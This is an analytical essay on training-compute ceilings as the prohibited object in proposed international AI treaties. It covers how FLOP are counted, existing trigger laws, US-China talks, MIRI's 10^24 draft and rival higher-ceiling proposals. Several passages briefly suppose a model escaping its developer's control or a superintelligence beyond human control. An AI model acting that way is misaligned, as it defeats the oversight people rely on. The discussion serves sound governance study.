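# Training-compute ceilings as the prohibited object in an international AI agreement

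## What a training-compute ceiling is and how training compute is counted

A training-compute ceiling is a legal limit on the total amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would forbid training any model that takes more than a million billion billion operations. Several drafts of an international agreement on AI make such a limit their main prohibition. The rationale is that models trained with more computation have, on the whole, turned out more capable, so a cap on computation ought to work as a rough cap on capability.

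Limiting training compute is an indirect way to restrict dangerous AI, and it addresses a drafting problem. A treaty has to define what it forbids well enough for a state to tell in advance whether an act is lawful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars states without nuclear arms from acquiring "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". It doesn't define those terms, but a bomb is a distinct object, and governments have seldom disagreed about what one is. A dangerous AI model is harder to identify because it is a file of numbers that looks much like the file of a harmless one. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it once it exists, and sometimes they find out late. Under a ban on "dangerous AI", a state therefore could not tell in advance whether its next project would be a breach.

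A numerical limit avoids this problem because a developer plans the size of a training run when it reserves the chips. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union also used a numerical limit, forbidding underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Neither government disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but they argued for years about how to measure the yield of each other's tests. A compute ceiling could similarly lead to disputes about how to count compute rather than what the limit means.

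### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters as the model processes large amounts of data. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations (FLOP) performed during training. They distinguish this total from the hardware's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 A100s running for a week, or 53 running for nearly two years. A ceiling in FLOP treats both runs the same. A limit in FLOP/s would instead apply to the cluster, whether or not anybody trained a model on it.

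For language models a rule of thumb gives the total from two inputs:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, chiefly the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text the model handles at once.

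DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because its technical report gives both inputs, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is therefore C = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The calculation counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only a small part of them. A drafter who defined N as all the parameters would get 6 × 10^25, eighteen times the correct figure.

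The same report gives hardware figures that can be used to check the estimate. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. If the run took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, each chip averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s, roughly a third of its rated 16-bit speed. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which has double the rated speed, so the fraction of that speed is correspondingly lower.) An inspector who knew the chips and the hours but not the model would have to guess the fraction. A guess of one half would give an estimate of 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

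Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method of measuring training compute exists, but they do not think it matters much, because the compute of the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year, which soon outweighs any difference between methods. That argument is fair for a law that uses compute only to select models for closer scrutiny, but weaker for a prohibition. Under a prohibition, developers would have every reason to train right up to the limit, where a discrepancy of 40 per cent would decide whether a state is in breach.

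A treaty also has to specify which computing counts toward the total. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training is any later training of that model, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Inference compute is the computing used each time someone runs the finished model.

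Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They write that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent to the pre-training figure, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of, and that other companies fine-tune the same model so often that constant re-measurement would be impractical. DeepSeek-V3's post-training was similarly small, taking 5,000 of 2.8 million chip-hours. But when the American company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as pre-training, so counting only pre-training would have missed about half of that run's compute. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a small amount of additional compute can produce a large gain in capability.

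The count excludes compute used for inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes any obligation on inference, although a model can often do better on a hard problem by reasoning longer or making many attempts. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

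### Where known models fall

These totals are easier to judge alongside the compute used to train existing models. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists the compute for that model and for Google's earlier T5, and Meta published a figure for Llama 3.1. OpenAI and xAI have not disclosed totals for GPT-4 and Grok 4, so the values here for those two models are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models.

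| Training compute (FLOP) | Model | Basis of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 × 10^22 | T5-11B (Google, 2019) | OpenAI's calculation |
| 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Developer's figure |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 6ND from published inputs |
| about 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | Developer's figure |
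| about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Epoch AI's estimate |

No training run in the table reaches 10^27, but the closed frontier models of 2026 have no firm public figures. If the largest run had kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4, the rate Heim and Koessler describe, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 by July 2026. This is an extrapolation, and developers may have used the extra compute for other things.

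DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and did at least as well on common benchmarks with about a sixth of the training compute. Because of such efficiency gains, some authors prefer to count effective compute, which multiplies the raw total by the efficiency gained since a base year. In raw compute, DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the strictest ceiling under discussion, 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 used about 20 times that ceiling.

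### Ceilings and triggers

Some laws already use training compute as a trigger threshold rather than a ceiling. Training above a trigger threshold is lawful, but certain duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider that meets these duties may train a model of any size.

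California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law does not forbid any training run. A 2023 US executive order, which Ansari lists as revoked, used the same threshold and required companies to report runs above it to the federal government.

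The two laws also show how many details of the count legislators have to define. The EU Act counts floating-point operations, while SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", so developers can't avoid its count by training with integer arithmetic. Both laws count more than pre-training. A recital of the EU Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, includes compute for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The choice of parameter count, N, can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. DeepSeek-V3 falls well below the EU threshold if N includes only active parameters, but would reach six times the threshold if N included all of them.

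These laws are only a partial precedent for a ceiling. They show that a legislature can base a legal duty on a FLOP total and expect companies to work out whether it applies to them, but not that a FLOP total is a sound basis for prohibition. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds at length, explicitly stop short of that claim. They consider training compute the best available first filter because a regulator can measure it easily and estimate it before training begins, but they call it "an imperfect proxy for risk" and say it should generally not determine by itself what a developer must do. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute, provided the regulator can lift them once a model proves harmless.

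Catching a harmless model is a more serious mistake under a ceiling than under a trigger. A trigger requires the developer to do some evaluations and paperwork, while a ceiling stops the model from being built, so nobody can show that it was harmless. Missing a dangerous model is also more serious under a ceiling, unless the treaty adds other provisions. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even when its training compute falls below 10^25, but a ceiling of 10^24 with no such provision would allow a run of 9 × 10^23 however dangerous the resulting model was. Supporters of a ceiling therefore need an argument that existing laws do not supply, namely that the danger above some line is grave enough to justify losing every harmless model above it.

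### What the United States and China have agreed

An international ceiling would need the consent of the United States and China above all, but their talks on AI have so far dealt with other things. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. According to the American readout, a further exchange would follow by November. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the relevant passages of both governments' statements. The quoted passages cover exchanging views on risks and benefits, preventing misuse, and keeping AI under human control, but contain no limit on training compute. Lonergan points out that the arrangements also lack any means of verification or enforcement, and she classes them as confidence-building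 measures rather than arms control.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and repeated the point about human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a change of tone, since Trump had argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted, however, that nobody announced what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

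The most definite result concerned weapons. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That commitment concerns how armed forces use AI and would leave every training run lawful. It is also thin as a legal matter: VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

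The officials' dialogue runs alongside the summits. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the dialogue's next session for 27 November. Earlier that month, Bessent said in a speech that the two sides would compare practices for testing advanced models before release and work on the incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

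The United States restricts only China's access to compute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. These export controls aim to preserve an American lead, whereas a common ceiling would also bind American companies. Trump has said his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

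The agenda under discussion is more basic than a treaty text. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November session begin by defining "major risk" and the kinds of model behaviour that amount to a serious loss of control, because the two countries cannot write joint rules until they share those definitions. The incident channel also lacks shared definitions. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

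## The case for a fixed ceiling below today's most capable models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement centred on a compute ceiling, written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They propose that the United States and China sign first and that other states join later. The agreement would delay artificial superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

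The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the draft requires the parties to presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the numerical limits without permission was aiming for superintelligence. It also lets states respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facility. A company that exceeded the ceiling to build a better translation model could therefore expose its country to that response.

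### The limits in Article IV

Article IV sets three numbers.

| Training run | Rule | For scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, prior approval and monitoring | T5-11B (2019), GPT-3 (2020) |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden | A tenth of the largest lawful new run |

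Before a run in the middle band, the government concerned must give the agreement's technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing, on site, wherever it takes place. They also check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the copies show worrying capabilities.

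This band starts low, at 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a 10^22 run costs about ten thousand dollars, which many university groups could afford. MIRI chose 10^22 so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by mistake, but a good deal of ordinary academic and commercial work would still need two foreign or domestic inspectors in the building.

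The technical body may grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or make approval the default for runs in the middle band. The American and Chinese governments can each veto an exception.

They can also veto any change to the numbers, so the ceiling is fixed only in the sense that no formula adjusts it automatically. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments accept it.

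An earlier version of the text accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article IV of that treaty has the same three numbers but a different procedure. A central agency reviews each declared run, which may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period. Exceptions need a two-thirds vote of the treaty's council. The earlier article has no approved list of methods and no requirement for American and Chinese signatures, and it requires the agency to keep information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

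The later draft shifts power from the agency to the two governments. That probably makes the draft easier for each of them to trust, since neither has to rely on an international body's word. But Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and no criteria for their decisions. A government that wanted to hold back its rival could refuse every application, which would lower the rival's effective ceiling from 10^24 to 10^22. The main deterrent would be fear of retaliation.

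### Models that already exist

The ban applies only to new training. People may keep using any model that exists when the agreement takes effect, including models far above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number above 10^25 FLOP at about 30, the first of which was GPT-4.

The draft makes this exemption because developers have published the weights (the parameters) of many large models, and governments can't recall all the copies. But governments can stop people from retraining those models on a large scale, which is the purpose of the 10^23 limit. The draft counts any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, so a developer can't continue pre-training Llama 3.1 for another 10^24 operations.

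The 10^23 FLOP limit allows modest updates. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, if its chips ran at the same rate as in pre-training, and a run of that size wouldn't need to be reported. Grok 4's reinforcement learning, by contrast, used about 2,500 times the limit if it accounted for half of the model's estimated total compute.

The MIRI draft cites two arms treaties as precedents for a limit below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire thousands of warheads. The comparison only partly fits, because those treaties made the parties give up weapons they already had. Under the draft, the owners of large models keep them, and nobody else may train models that match them. This arrangement is closer to the Non-Proliferation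 Treaty, which divides states into those that had nuclear arms by a certain date and those that didn't. It also rewards any developer who finishes a very large training run just before the agreement takes effect.

Exempting existing models is safe only if those models are themselves safe. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. Inspectors could therefore focus on detecting whether anyone was training a new model, which is much easier than monitoring how people use existing ones. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the draft exempts all models that exist on the day it takes effect, including newer ones.

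MIRI argues that if somebody trains a dangerous model before an agreement exists, governments will have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors, which would take much more invasive monitoring. This is one of its main replies to people who would rather wait and pause later. MIRI also cites OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system existed before the agreement did, the exemption for existing models would leave it in lawful use, and the parties would need new rules on what it could do.

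### Why the authors count operations

The authors would prefer to limit capability directly, but they settle for limiting training compute. They give four reasons, adapted from a 2025 paper by Erben and colleagues.

Training compute roughly tracks capability, although a smaller run with better data and methods can beat a larger one, as DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4. MIRI expects compute to track capability more closely under the agreement because the agreement would also restrict research into better methods. The first reason for the ceiling therefore depends on those research restrictions working.

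A developer can also calculate the compute before training starts, which matters more for a ban than for a reporting duty. Outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle, because training needs specialised chips that inspectors can monitor. Training cost also rises with compute, so the high thresholds in existing laws spare small developers, who can't afford runs of that size. This argument is weaker for a million-dollar ceiling, which would stop many organisations that have never trained anything near the frontier.

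MIRI also lists limitations, including the lack of a standard method for counting compute. Researchers also know much less about the effect of compute used in post-training or inference than about the effect of pre-training compute. The draft explicitly addresses one counting problem by using either the total operations in the developer's number format or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Developers therefore can't reduce the count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

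### Why testing may come too late

The main argument for a compute ceiling is that it applies before a model is trained. People can find out what a model can do only after training it, and by then they may not be able to contain it if it is dangerous enough. A rule that takes effect when a test finds dangerous capabilities would apply only once the dangerous model already existed.

A possible alternative is to predict capability. Developers use "scaling laws", which Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020, to relate pre-training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about the same proportion, so a company can train several small models and extrapolate to the loss of a large one.

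MIRI gives two reasons why this isn't enough for a treaty. First, loss doesn't directly measure real-world capability. Nobody can infer from a few per cent improvement in text prediction whether a model will be able to design a pathogen or do AI research. A forecaster can relate loss to benchmark scores, but then has to show that the benchmark reflects performance on real tasks, which is notoriously hard. Second, the extrapolation assumes that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both keep improving. MIRI suggests that prediction might become feasible if the agreement stopped that improvement.

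The argument is convincing about prediction, but the claim that testing after training comes too late needs more support. Developers routinely train a model, test it and decide not to release it, and for most kinds of harm that is soon enough. It is too late only if the model can do serious damage before release, for example by escaping its developer's control, or if thieves take the weights. Another possibility, which worries Scher and colleagues, is that a model able to do AI research could help its developer produce much more capable successors within months or a few years, without anyone outside the company using it.

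Models can also be tested during training, instead of only predicting their capabilities beforehand or testing them afterwards. The draft relies on this for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where the technical body can examine partly trained models and order a pause. If that works below the ceiling, why wouldn't it work above it? MIRI's general answer is that the tests shouldn't be trusted very far, because evaluators often fail to draw out everything a model can do and test results may not carry over to the outside world. Such an error probably wouldn't matter much at 10^23 FLOP, but it might at 10^27.

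### How the authors chose 10^24

These arguments don't establish a specific ceiling. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other system with a notable dangerous capability. Its researchers chose 10^24 FLOP because they thought it was below the danger level with current algorithms, and they say they aren't committed to that number.

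MIRI wanted the ceiling below the frontier to leave a margin, because it didn't know where the danger starts and thought the best models of 2025 might already be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up work inside the companies.

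The margin also has to absorb progress made before the agreement takes effect. MIRI imagined a delay of one or two years and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10^24 run would match a 2025 run of 3 × 10^24 after one year, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and one of 9 × 10^24 after two. MIRI added that more recent data suggested a much faster trend. The proposed limits nevertheless stayed the same in MIRI's May 2026 summary and in the conference version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published that July, so some of the margin has presumably gone.

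MIRI calls the choice a gamble and is betting that 10^24 FLOP, used with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins, isn't enough for superintelligence. Because nobody checks which methods a developer uses below 10^22 FLOP, MIRI is also betting that any discoveries from secret, illicit research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough.

### What uncertainty justifies

MIRI defends its caution with an analogy. A driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should slam on the brakes. That is good advice, but it depends on more than her uncertainty about the distance. She also knows that going over the cliff would kill her and that stopping would delay her by only a few minutes. If the hazard were a kerb, she would only need to slow down, even in equally thick fog.

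So ignorance about the danger level can't justify the ceiling without a premise about the size of the harm. In its simplest form, a lower ceiling is worth having if

Δp × H > B

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe from choosing the lower ceiling over a higher one, H is the harm if the catastrophe happens, and B is the benefit that people lose because nobody may train the models in between. Not knowing how much compute is dangerous makes Δp hard to estimate. It doesn't make Δp large.

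Scher and colleagues take human extinction as the harm, and they say that many experts put the chance of it from future AI at around 10 per cent. That figure covers AI development as a whole, so it can't be used as Δp, the difference in risk between one ceiling and another. But suppose that a ceiling of 10^24 instead of 10^26 removed one hundredth of the risk, or 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million expected deaths avoided, and a government that accepted this estimate would tolerate a considerable loss of useful software. If the worst outcome were instead a cyberattack that killed 10,000 people, the same Δp, with the same uncertainty, would save ten lives in expectation, and the ceiling would be very hard to defend. Somebody who doesn't accept that extinction is a realistic outcome therefore has little reason to accept the 10^24 ceiling.

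Accepting the premise makes it hard to decide how low the ceiling should be. If a small reduction in the risk of extinction justifies a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26, it might also justify 10^23 instead of 10^24. One reader commenting online thought that superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, and concluded that no plan should depend on a limit that nobody could enforce. The proposal sets the ceiling at 10^24 partly so that people can keep the benefits of AI, and partly because existing models provide some evidence about what is safe.

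Another reader used that evidence to object from the other side, arguing that the agreement should allow more computing power because runs as large as the largest known one, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, had caused no catastrophe. The draft requires registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and 16 chips at half of their 16-bit speed would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat that run. The reader suggested raising the threshold to 64 chips, which would take about 50 years to reach the frontier even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. One of the authors replied that 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve these times, and that they disagreed mostly because the reader was measuring against 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the authors against 10^24. By the authors' measure, 16 chips would need two years to reach the forbidden level, and 64 would need six months.

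The reply explains the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because the reader's point also applies to the ceiling. If 5 × 10^26 FLOP has proved survivable, the reader can ask why the agreement should forbid anything above a five-hundredth of that. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence about the methods developers used in those runs, but it is weaker evidence about the same amount of compute with the methods available a year or two later. However, the draft addresses later methods by banning the research and checking each large run against the approved list. If those measures worked perfectly from the first day, another run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would probably produce something similar to the models already in use, and the low ceiling would prevent little harm.

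The low ceiling is therefore best understood as insurance against the failure of the research ban. If the ban failed completely and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take between five and six years for a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP to match the largest run of 2025, which used about 500 times as much compute. Under a ceiling of 5 × 10^26, new models could pass that run immediately. The delay under the lower ceiling is a substantial benefit, but its value depends on how likely the ban is to fail and how fast algorithms improve, and the argument from uncertainty doesn't settle either.

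Another argument for a low ceiling is that setting it too low is easier to correct than setting it too high, because governments can raise a ceiling but can't undo the creation of a superintelligence. This is a good reason to start low, provided that the parties can later learn that a higher ceiling would be safe. Under the draft, the technical body may test new models to revise the thresholds, but apart from the exceptions those models will all be below 10^24. Such tests could show that the ceiling is too high, but they could hardly show that 10^25 is safe with newer methods, because nobody would be allowed to train a model of that size with those methods.

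## The case for a higher ceiling, or for a line that triggers inspection

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed it in a treaty text that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil while working at Conjecture, an AI company. Some later proposals set the ceiling as much as a thousand times higher. Others have no ceiling and use training compute only to decide which runs governments should inspect. Either change would require less of states at the start, which might persuade more of them to sign.

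### The 2023 treaty draft

Article II of Miotti's text sets two thresholds. States must prohibit all AI systems, civilian or military, above the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers and users of systems above the "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. The lower threshold would cover a lot of ordinary work. Sixteen H100s would cross it in about 17 hours, and T5-11B was trained with 33 times that much compute in 2019.

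The prohibition covers "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use", and no article exempts models that already exist. GPT-4 was eight months old when the text appeared and far above the limit, so OpenAI would have had to delete it. Today the same clause would require states to stop people from keeping Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download. Most signatories would probably be in breach on the first day. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by letting people continue using existing models.

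The text also defines a floating-point operation as a 32-bit one. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic at 16 or 8 bits, so a literal reading would leave most of it uncounted. Miotti presumably meant 32 bits as a common unit, but the definition includes no rule for converting other formats.

A separate paragraph bans human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence", however little compute went into them. This closes a gap in the numerical rule, since a training run with very good methods might produce a dangerous model below 10^24 FLOP. But it brings back the drafting problem that the number was supposed to solve, because the text defines human-level AI as performing at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" without naming the tasks or a test. Two governments could disagree about whether the chatbots of 2026 already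 qualify, and nothing in the treaty would settle the dispute.

Miotti expected the thresholds to fall over time. Article III states that dangerous AI will need less compute as algorithms and prompting techniques improve. It requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, but it includes no formula or voting rule. Article VI gives the power to adjust both thresholds to an international agency, which could also lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that people could build superintelligence safely. But the parties only promise to negotiate about creating that agency. Until it existed, the thresholds could presumably change only by agreement, and a state that benefited from the existing number could refuse to change it.

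### Ceilings above 10^24

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in four proposed agreements, including MIRI's. Some entries need qualifying when compared with the proposals themselves.

One of the two highest ceilings comes from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* from the 2025 edition of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP on all the computation behind any AI output, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which an AI system runs. He also sets lower thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s. Developers would only have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP and report the totals, so Koopmanschap and Barten overstate the training rule when they describe the lower thresholds as a licensing regime. The hardware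 rule is stricter. According to Aguirre's *Appendixes*, a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing.

The other is *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it sets the same ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, adds a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, and requires licences starting at 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. Miotti had thus raised his own ceiling a thousandfold, from well below the compute used to train the largest models of the day to above it.

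Koopmanschap and Barten also list a ban at 10^25 FLOP, which they attribute to Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). That paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposes a "pause button", a set of chip controls that would stop training above some threshold. However, its discussion of thresholds mentions 10^25 only as an example of the figures in regulatory proposals, and describes crossing that level as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the entry may record what the group had in mind, but it is weak evidence of a worked-out ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more specific about revising the threshold, suggesting that experts meet regularly and adjust it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed.

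Another treaty text, by Bilge, has a clearer ceiling in that range. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Bilge's text forbids runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's estimated total, and reserves runs above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory. Miotti and Wasil suggested a similar exemption above 10^24 in another paper, though their treaty text doesn't include it. A joint laboratory makes sense if the main danger is misuse by the model's owner, but it does much less to reduce the danger that nobody can control the model.

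| Proposal | Forbidden | Regulated | What regulation means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti (2023 treaty text) | Above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI at any size | From 10^21 FLOP | Proof of safeguards |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | From 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s | Approval and monitoring of runs; registration of clusters |
| Bilge's treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues report it | Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | From 10^23 FLOP | Joint laboratory only |
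| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, cited only as an example | No separate figure | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s | From 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence |
| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP, or running above 10^20 FLOP/s | From 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Registration of runs; permission for clusters |

### What a speed limit adds

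A limit on total training compute doesn't restrict how fast a finished model runs or how many copies run together. Aguirre wants to limit both quantities because he thinks superintelligence could come from a lot of computation at either stage.

His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s, which leaves a lot of room for efficient models. At two operations per active parameter, a model like DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. At the maximum lawful speed, it could in principle produce more than a billion tokens a second, or more than 100 million if the chips averaged a tenth of their rated speed. If a model of that size could do useful AI research, its owner could lawfully run a huge number of copies to do it.

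The way speed is measured also needs work. Aguirre defines speed as the computation needed for the next output in a series, divided by the time between outputs, but he suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation. The two measures would differ greatly for a company that answers millions of unrelated users from one cluster.

A speed limit on training clusters would also give other states time to react. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, while one running at 10^19 FLOP/s needs more than three years. If the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to training, it would constrain developers long before the limit on total compute does, since a six-month run at 10^19 FLOP/s would reach only 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A government that wanted to break the agreement quickly would first have to assemble a larger cluster, and other governments might notice.

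To help enforce such a limit, Aguirre suggests building chips that each connect only to an approved list of others, which would cap the size of a cluster. But he concedes that as chips improve, the same limit will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single chips.

### The argument for forbidding only the next step

Aguirre distinguishes between AI that governments must prohibit and AI that they must manage. He thinks a prohibition needs a line that is as clear as possible and that other states can check. Powerful general-purpose AI already exists and raises many borderline cases, so he would leave it to regulators and courts. The international ceiling would then only have to prevent superintelligence. When he published the 10^27 FLOP figure, it exceeded the training compute of any existing model, so no company would have had to withdraw a product, and developers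 would still have had some room to build better ones.

He also thinks governments would lose little of real value by stopping there. *Keep the Future Human* argues that a superintelligence beyond human control would be beyond its owner's control too. If humanity lost control to AI, the American government would lose control of the United States and the Communist Party would lose control of China. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason not to build superintelligence, and would want a treaty mainly to be sure that its rivals weren't building it either.

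A high ceiling should also be easier to monitor, because fewer organisations could afford to break it. At the price per operation that MIRI assumes, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about a billion dollars, compared with a million for 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that a lower threshold lets smaller facilities violate an agreement, which are harder for inspectors to find.

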